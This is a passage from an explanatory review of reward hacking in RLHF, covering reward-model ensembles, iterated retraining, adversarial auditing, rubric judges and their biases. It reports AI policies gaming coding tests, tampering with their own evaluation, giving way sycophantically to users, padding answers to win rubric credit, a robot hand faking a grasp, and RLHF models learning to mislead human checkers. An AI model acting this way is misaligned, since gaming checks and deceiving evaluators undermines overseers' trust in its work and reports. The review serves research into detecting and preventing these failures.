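The correlation in the earlier example with simple noise was 0.71. With that correlation and normally distributed scores, a policy that picks at random from the better-scoring half of its outputs is sure to raise quality by at least 0.14 (*g* = 0.80, χ² = 1). If it picks from the top tenth (*g* = 1.75, χ² = 9), the formula guarantees only that quality won't fall by more than 0.48. With simple noise, quality would actually rise by about 0.56 in the first case and 1.24 in the second. The formula has to allow for much worse errors than simple noise, so it guarantees an improvement only under very light optimisation.

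In five test environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng's policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method, and varied less in performance as the true correlation changed. The guarantee covers only outputs that the starting policy could produce, and a developer has to estimate the correlation from an independent measure of quality.

### Distrusting uncertain scores

Developers can also train several reward models and lower an output's score when the models disagree. This *ensemble* approach relies on the models making different mistakes. In the earlier example with independent noise, averaging four scorers raises the quality of best-of-100 from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each scorer's noise variance were common to all of them, averaging even an unlimited number of scorers would raise it only to about 2.05.

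Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and disagreement between them can't reveal an error they all make.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) combines disagreement among learned value estimates with disagreement among annotators, and gives rewards less weight where either is high. Singha assumes that the amount of this disagreement limits the reward's average error. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated control tasks with simulated annotators. Those results may not carry over to fiction, where readers often disagree because their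 tastes differ. Discounting every story that divides readers could push a policy towards stories that nobody much likes or dislikes.

### What caution costs

Any limit on optimisation also limits the possible improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' model, doubling the greatest possible gain takes four times the KL budget. A strong KL penalty can also limit what a policy learns when the reward is sound. When Ackermann and colleagues trained their smallest policy on school mathematics with an answer key, it got 52.1% of test questions right without a KL penalty and 44.2% with one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training without a penalty made exploits less common. A strong penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back towards its original mixture of honest answers and exploits.

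The penalty's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks when the reward was easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same mathematics problems, using a language-model judge that could see the correct answers. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

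Developers can't use the proxy score to choose the right strength of penalty, because the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. They can't use Goldilocks' law either, because it shows only that some amount of optimisation can help. Some researchers look for a warning of reward hacking in the policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward's gradient grew as reward hacking began, but they warn that the gradient could mislead if the reward model has broad errors. A developer would therefore still need some outside judgement of quality to know whether the gradient was a reliable signal.

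That judgement can be useful even if it is fallible, because choosing a stopping point optimises against it only weakly. Picking the best of 20 saved policies is a form of best-of-20, which by the usual formula applies about 2 nats of optimisation against the outside judge, whereas training can apply a hundred nats or more against the reward model. For open-ended tasks, a developer could therefore use a small amount of careful human reading to choose among the saved policies, where it would be much more effective than in scoring every output during training.

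## Can repairing and retraining the reward model keep pace with the model it trains?

The impossibility theorems concern a fixed reward model, but developers can update it. They train the policy for a while, collect judgements on its new outputs, refit the reward model and train again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems rarely run this loop only once.

Optimisation helps repair the reward model by making its errors common. In the earlier example, only one output in 1,000 was flawed, so a random sample of comparisons would hardly show the problem. After heavy optimisation, nearly every output would have the flaw, and a few hundred judgements could expose it.

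### What repeated retraining could gain

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve, in which the gain in quality at distance *d* is d(a − b·log d). Suppose that developers divide the distance into *k* equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from the beginning, it covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). The total for *k* rounds is

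R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k. Setting the slope to zero, as before, puts the peak at

d* = k × exp(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b·d*. Both the distance and the gain at the peak are *k* times what a single reward model allows. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.30, one reward model gives a gain of 3.1 at a distance of 10.3, while four rounds give 12.4 at a distance of 41. Under these assumptions there is no ceiling, because more rounds always raise the peak.

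Gao and colleagues caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, since the curve should break down over very short distances. The formula also assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up and that *a* and *b* stay constant, which means a policy is as easy to improve in the tenth round as in the first. If each round instead gained half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first round's, or 6.2 in this example.

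### What happens over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the loop over four rounds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the gold model compared answers the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new proxy, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

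Retraining clearly helped. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. The fourth round also did much better than the first when the amount of data was held constant, so the benefit came partly from judging newer outputs. But improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

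The results also cast doubt on adding up the distances. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy in every round and kept only the accumulated comparisons. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The experiment is not a clean test of the 2022 formula, because each round ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at its peak. Stopping earlier might have given later rounds a better policy to start from.

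Retraining can even reinforce a reward model's errors, because the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulated this loop with a small neural network as the reward model. The policy first moved towards the best output, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model's errors. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and using a larger one helped substantially.

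Their remedy accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the next reward model. The practical version compares two successive reward models and penalises outputs whose scores fell after the last retraining, since these were probably overrated. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter policy with 817 questions. A language-model judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary one's 201 times, with 374 ties. Another version, which used the simulated judge's preferences to correct each candidate's score, won by 440 to 256. But a developer who could consult an accurate judge that often would have little need for a reward model.

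Habits that tend to appear in good answers are particularly hard to remove. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Retraining did not substantially suppress the habit until the fifth round, when quality also improved more slowly.

### Correcting only the mistakes

The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourages changing the original reward when it ranks two behaviours as people do. If it ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse behaviour's score rather than raising the better one's. Without these restrictions, the corrected reward began to overrate the reference policy's mistakes.

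The method guarantees that if another round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof measures each run of a policy by its regret, the amount lost through bad decisions. A policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has no regret under that reward, so none of its runs can rank below the reference policy's. The repaired reward is also consistent with all the human comparisons, so people can't have ranked those runs lower either.

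The guarantee requires people to compare every run of one policy with every run of the other, judge by regret and make no mistakes. It also requires training to find the best policy for the repaired reward. No one could meet these conditions for stories, and meeting them would guarantee only that the trained policy matches the reference policy. A separate theorem shows that average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but it assumes that true reward depends linearly on known features, and it covers a version of the method that the researchers did not test.

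The method beat the reference policy in all four simulated tasks: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a grid world. The comparisons came from the true reward, with some random noise, instead of from people. The researchers also trained policies against the finished rewards for longer than they had during repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task, so the repaired insulin reward was still reliable only for a limited amount of training.

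### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Developers can also train another policy to attack the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded an attacker for responses that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the errors the attacker found in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

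The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than one produced by the attack, with no human labelling needed. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error in choosing when to stop training. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that both reward models share.

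*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly found that policies drifted less when their reward models had been adversarially trained, and that a language-model judge preferred these policies' answers.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train an auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. An attacking policy learns to get high scores while avoiding detection by the auditor. The researchers then train the final policy with a reduced reward for any output that the auditor flags as a likely exploit. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

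| Method | Gave way when a user disputed a correct answer | Helpfulness score | Gamed the tests in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

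Because the last two methods used outputs from the same attacker, their results suggest that detecting exploits during training worked better than teaching the reward model about them beforehand. However, the researchers checked the auditor's examples of good answers against task-specific ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack. The auditor also stays fixed while the final policy trains, so the policy might learn to get past it if trained for much longer.

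Other systems update both the reward model and the policy during training. *Cooper* (2025) trains the two together, but on tasks with reference answers and with help from an external language model. For open-ended tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates for three rounds between training a critic and training the model that revises its work in response to the critic. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, because updating both at once makes training unstable. Motwani and colleagues change the rubric's criteria as the policy trains.

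Damani and colleagues use a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. They suggest that once a trick becomes common in the policy's outputs, the discriminator uses it to identify them, and the reward for the trick falls. They tried this on a coding task in which the policy could tamper with its own evaluation. Training with both the discriminator and the flawed test reward produced high accuracy with very little reward hacking. Training with the discriminator alone also led to little hacking, but barely improved accuracy. That is discouraging for open-ended tasks, which have no test reward to combine with the discriminator.

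### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A successful repair can move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, with four runs at each penalty.

As the length penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at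 their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, and that reward models tend to favour confidence anyway.

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes something useful, even if the true quality of every test output is known. The proof keeps the test data and both versions of the reward model the same, and changes only the starting policy. Suppose developers correct a reward model's bias towards long answers. The policy will become more concise if its shorter answers say the same thing in fewer words, but overconfident if they leave out doubts, and the test scores will be the same either way.

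To tell these cases apart, developers need to measure true quality, the targeted bias and other likely biases in the policies produced before and after the correction. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues reported all of this evidence. Even a full comparison could not rule out that the correction had replaced the targeted bias with one that nobody measured.

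In a retest of one published correction on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Optimisation responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, so the overall figure was misleading.

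Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment fits this pattern, since the policy exploited their retrained reward model mostly through different habits than before. Retraining can still improve quality if each new error does less harm than the one it replaces, and their story-writing model did benefit from repeated searches for new exploits.

### What fresh judgements cost

Each round of retraining needs correct judgements of outputs unlike any that people have judged before. The table roughly estimates the cost of these judgements for stories of 550 words, the average in the LitBench test set. It assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so reading a pair takes 4.4 minutes. It also assumes pay of $20 an hour, one reader per pair and no extra time to decide.

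| Comparisons per round | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (about the minimum for Gao and colleagues' proxies to improve much on chance) | 147 hours | $2,900 |
| 15,000 (the number Baldo and colleagues added for their refit) | 1,100 hours | $22,000 |
| 90,000 (the training set for Gao and colleagues' main experiments) | 6,600 hours | $132,000 |

A large company could afford any of these, even with several readers per pair. Delay is a bigger obstacle to frequent repair. Fifty readers would need about three working days to make 15,000 comparisons. Renewing the reward model every five steps in a 200-step run would take 40 such rounds, or about 120 working days and $880,000. Baldo and colleagues had a language model search for tricks instead. This avoids the wait, but the repair then depends on which tricks the language model finds.

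Accuracy is harder to achieve. Each new round would need judgements on pairs sampled from the same trained policy, and in OpenAI's summarisation research, agreement was lowest on pairs of this kind. More comparisons can compensate for random disagreement between judges. But if the policy has learned to mislead most judges in the same way, the retrained reward model will learn their mistake, and more comparisons will only make it learn that mistake more precisely.

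## Do stronger judges and written rubrics solve the problem?

Retraining on fresh labels can't remove an error that most judges share. Developers might avoid the error by using a language-model judge that is harder to mislead, or a rubric, which replaces one broad question about quality with many narrow ones. Stronger judges give much less undeserved credit. But a policy's answers can meet more of a rubric's criteria while the strongest judges rate them worse overall.

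### How a rubric becomes a reward

A training rubric usually belongs to a single prompt. Its weights are positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge marks each criterion 1 if it holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, combines these verdicts as follows:

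reward = (Σ⁺ w × g + Σ⁻ |w| × (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

*w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is the judge's verdict. Σ⁺ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ⁻ sums over those with negative weights, and the sum in the denominator covers them all. An answer earns the weight of a desirable criterion by meeting it and the weight of an undesirable one by avoiding it, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

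Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest and ice | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists two signs of a possible fracture | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes |

The short answer's reward is (4 + 0 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and the long answer's is (4 + 3 + 1 + 0)/10 = 0.8. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would make the long one more likely, including its false claim. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the long answer scores higher because the rubric gives 3 points for the extra information and only 2 for avoiding the false claim.

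A mistaken judge causes a different problem. If it credited the short answer with two signs of a fracture when the answer mentioned only one, the reward would rise from 0.7 to 1.0, and the policy would learn that one sign is enough.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two problems. They trained one 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and another on science questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They repeated both runs with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores had to come from how they applied the criteria.

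The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one check but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong, with each criterion counted according to its weight.

| Questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
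| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to get credit from the judge that the panel would not give. The training still did some good. In the medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell slightly to 0.36 by step 450.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

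Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models sort them by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, like the single sign of a fracture above. In another 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make all three kinds of error rarer without eliminating any of them.

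### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

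| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy's answers had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Policies trained against the weak judge declined further. The science policy trained against the strong judge declined least, but even it beat the original model on only 37.6% of prompts when judged without a rubric.

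The researchers suggest that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding answers for what they include. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for the absence of errors or other faults. Rubrics tend to lean this way because a writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

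During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, since the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see if the decline disappeared. A length penalty alone might not fix the decline, because a policy can replace one bias with another, as Lamparth and colleagues found.

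### How far to trust the reference panel

The rubric-free judges still had written instructions. Their prompt named five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and told them to put a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes, which made the comparison harder for the trained policy. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that were false. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the number of criteria met was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Readers would still encounter more mistakes, but the lower rating doesn't show that each claim had become more likely to be false.

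The researchers checked the panel by comparing its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and reaches 100 when every verdict matches.

| Judge | Match with medical experts | Match with science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
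| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

The panel members matched experts about as well as experts match one another on similar tasks. But the strong judge matched experts just as well, so these figures don't show whether the panel or the judge was right when the panel overruled it. Some of the 15–28% of new credits counted as wrong in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's mistakes. The case against the weak judge is firmer, because experts also agreed with it less and its wrong credits increased as training went on.

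Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel can miss an error that all its members share. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that a reward from an AI judge reflects that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three companies to reduce the risk of shared errors, but acknowledge that they can't rule them out. They had the computing budget for only one run per condition, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

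### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalisation gap, is how much the policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric.

To calculate the gap, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy would find those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

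gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Both logarithms are averages per token. A gap of −0.3 would mean that a typical token is about 26% less probable when the policy isn't given the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it.

This works because even an untrained model does well if it can read the criteria. On the medical questions, the panel gave the original model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The score with the rubric visible stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training against the weak judge, so it was a stable point of comparison.

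In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end, so a developer watching only that score would not have stopped early. However, stopping late did little harm here. With the weak medical judge and three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score out of 100, while using the gap to choose lost at most 0.13.

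The signal also can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself following the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, but the rubric-free judges preferred the original model to the trained policy. A developer would still need someone to read the answers without the rubric.

### Changing the criteria during training

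A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Language models write many training rubrics, and stock criteria such as "well-organised" recur across prompts, so a habit that satisfies one of them is rewarded on almost every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a new random selection of criteria at each step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable.

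Suppose an answer leads its group by 4 points, and each criterion has an even chance of being left out. On average, the lead shrinks to 2 points, whether it came from one criterion worth 4 points or four criteria worth 1 point each. But the lead from a single criterion vanishes half the time, while the lead from four criteria vanishes one time in 16. The reward for a trick that exploits one criterion is therefore much less consistent, which should make the trick slower to learn. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and have not established that it explains their results.

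Researchers trained policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a gold judge to grade the policies' answers on separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token, so developers may be able to afford such a judge for occasional checks but not for scoring every training answer. The table shows the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

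| Share of criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria (dropout) mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. In the science runs, the policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. By late in training, the policy without dropout was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the maximum length. Dropout would therefore mainly help a developer who trained for too long. But in the medical runs, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave worse late scores than using them all.

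Some rubrics ask for the same thing more than once. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each has an even chance of being left out, the requirement disappears entirely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. But giving more weight to whichever criteria best separated the current answers lowered the late medical score from 28.2, the result with an unchanged rubric, to 27.0. They suspect this method puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

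Dropout varies which criteria count but never adds a missing one. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) revise the rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers. They argue that a rubric written beforehand can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. Their method addresses the gap Mahmoud and colleagues found if the comparisons reveal the new faults. A judge that already favours long, complete answers might only propose more content for the rubric to require.

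### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted a single known bias in each training run. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter judge graded the answer normally, and another checked it for a particular feature. If the feature was present, the answer got a bonus of 0.5. This is large, given that the paper counts an answer as successful if its normal score is above 0.5.

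The experiments covered four features: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer within the answer. Each feature had one run on instruction-following tasks and one on medical conversations, and each run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias toward the feature, and the normal score then stalled or fell while the total score kept rising.

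Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so a developer who tested a judge with 200 steps of training would have seen only three of the six problems. On the instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116, the bonus for format at step 301 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478.

The researchers think the delay depends on how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and training for quality made them more frequent before the policy needed to optimise for the bonus. This pattern roughly held across all six runs, though that is a small sample for a general rule.

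The damage also varied by bias. On the medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, and ordinary training raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policies that exploited favoured words and phrases of blessing scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, still slightly above the original. These results suggest that a judge's most harmful bias may also be one of the last to become apparent.

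### Why a good evaluator can be a poor training signal

The weak medical judge was only about four points worse than the strong one in the expert comparison, but it produced several times as many wrong credits in training. This is further evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how well it will train a policy.

One reason is that training changes the balance of a judge's errors. On answers from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17.1% of medical criteria, giving undeserved credit on 10.3% and wrongly withholding it on 6.8%. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical training without dropout, the same judge gave undeserved credit on about 40% of criteria, and at the end of training it wrongly withheld credit on no more than 3.1%. The two experiments used different policies and test questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But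 we would expect this change, because optimisation moves the policy towards answers the judge overrates and away from those it underrates.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges that reason at length before giving a verdict resist this better. The rubric experiment is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not, but GPT-OSS-120B may be a better judge for other reasons. Both judges also had to write a short explanation before each verdict, and this did not protect GPT-4o-mini. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, judges that reasoned were better evaluators, but the policies trained with them usually reached a lower peak. Reasoning may help more with narrow criteria, such as whether an answer lists two signs of a fracture, than with deciding which of two stories is better, but no experiment here compares the two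 kinds of task directly.

Optimising a judge's instructions runs into the same difficulty as training a policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote the instructions of another that rated software from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the system recorded a default of 3 for everything. Because most of the reference scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

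Wahi later rewrote the judge's rubric over six rounds and found that the gains levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which the judge gave its output. This is one practitioner's experience with 54 codebases. Human engineers scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

### Does judging improve with capability?

More capable models are clearly better at applying narrow criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested possible training judges, agreement with the panel on medical answers ranged from 61.9% for a small open model, which gave credit far too freely, to 92.6% for GPT-5. Agreement with human experts levelled off at a macro-F1 of about 80, but experts agree with one another at about the same level, so we can't tell from this test whether the best models are still improving.

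Progress is much less clear when the judge has to choose the criteria itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

Even the human researchers often disagreed. Four of them scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also requiring the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The benchmark therefore covers the pairs where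 researchers found the choice clearest, and a model trained on ordinary pairs would have a much noisier target.

With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on a subset of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

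A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little reasoning and could not search the web. More reasoning and web search might improve the models' results, but giving the researchers more time might also change the preferences that the models are scored against.

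Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error is too wide to rank the models against one another, but a model scoring near chance would fall well short of the 77% estimated for a researcher, even at the top of that margin.

Models do far better at a related task in which they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage was 1.15 to 4.37 times. A model can recover from a poor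 first guess in this setting because the next experiment will show that it was wrong. Judging stories or personal advice is closer to the task in *TASTE*, where only other people's opinions could correct a judge.

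## What happens when the trained model learns what its judges like?

Judges can only assess what an output shows them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes the failure.

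A reward model could have predicted those people's choices perfectly and still trained the hand to do the wrong thing. Collecting more comparisons brings a reward model's scores closer to the choices people make, but it doesn't bring those choices closer to the ones people would make if they could see everything relevant. To help people choose better, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It is much less obvious what to add to an essay or a piece of advice to help people judge it.

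### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem for text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

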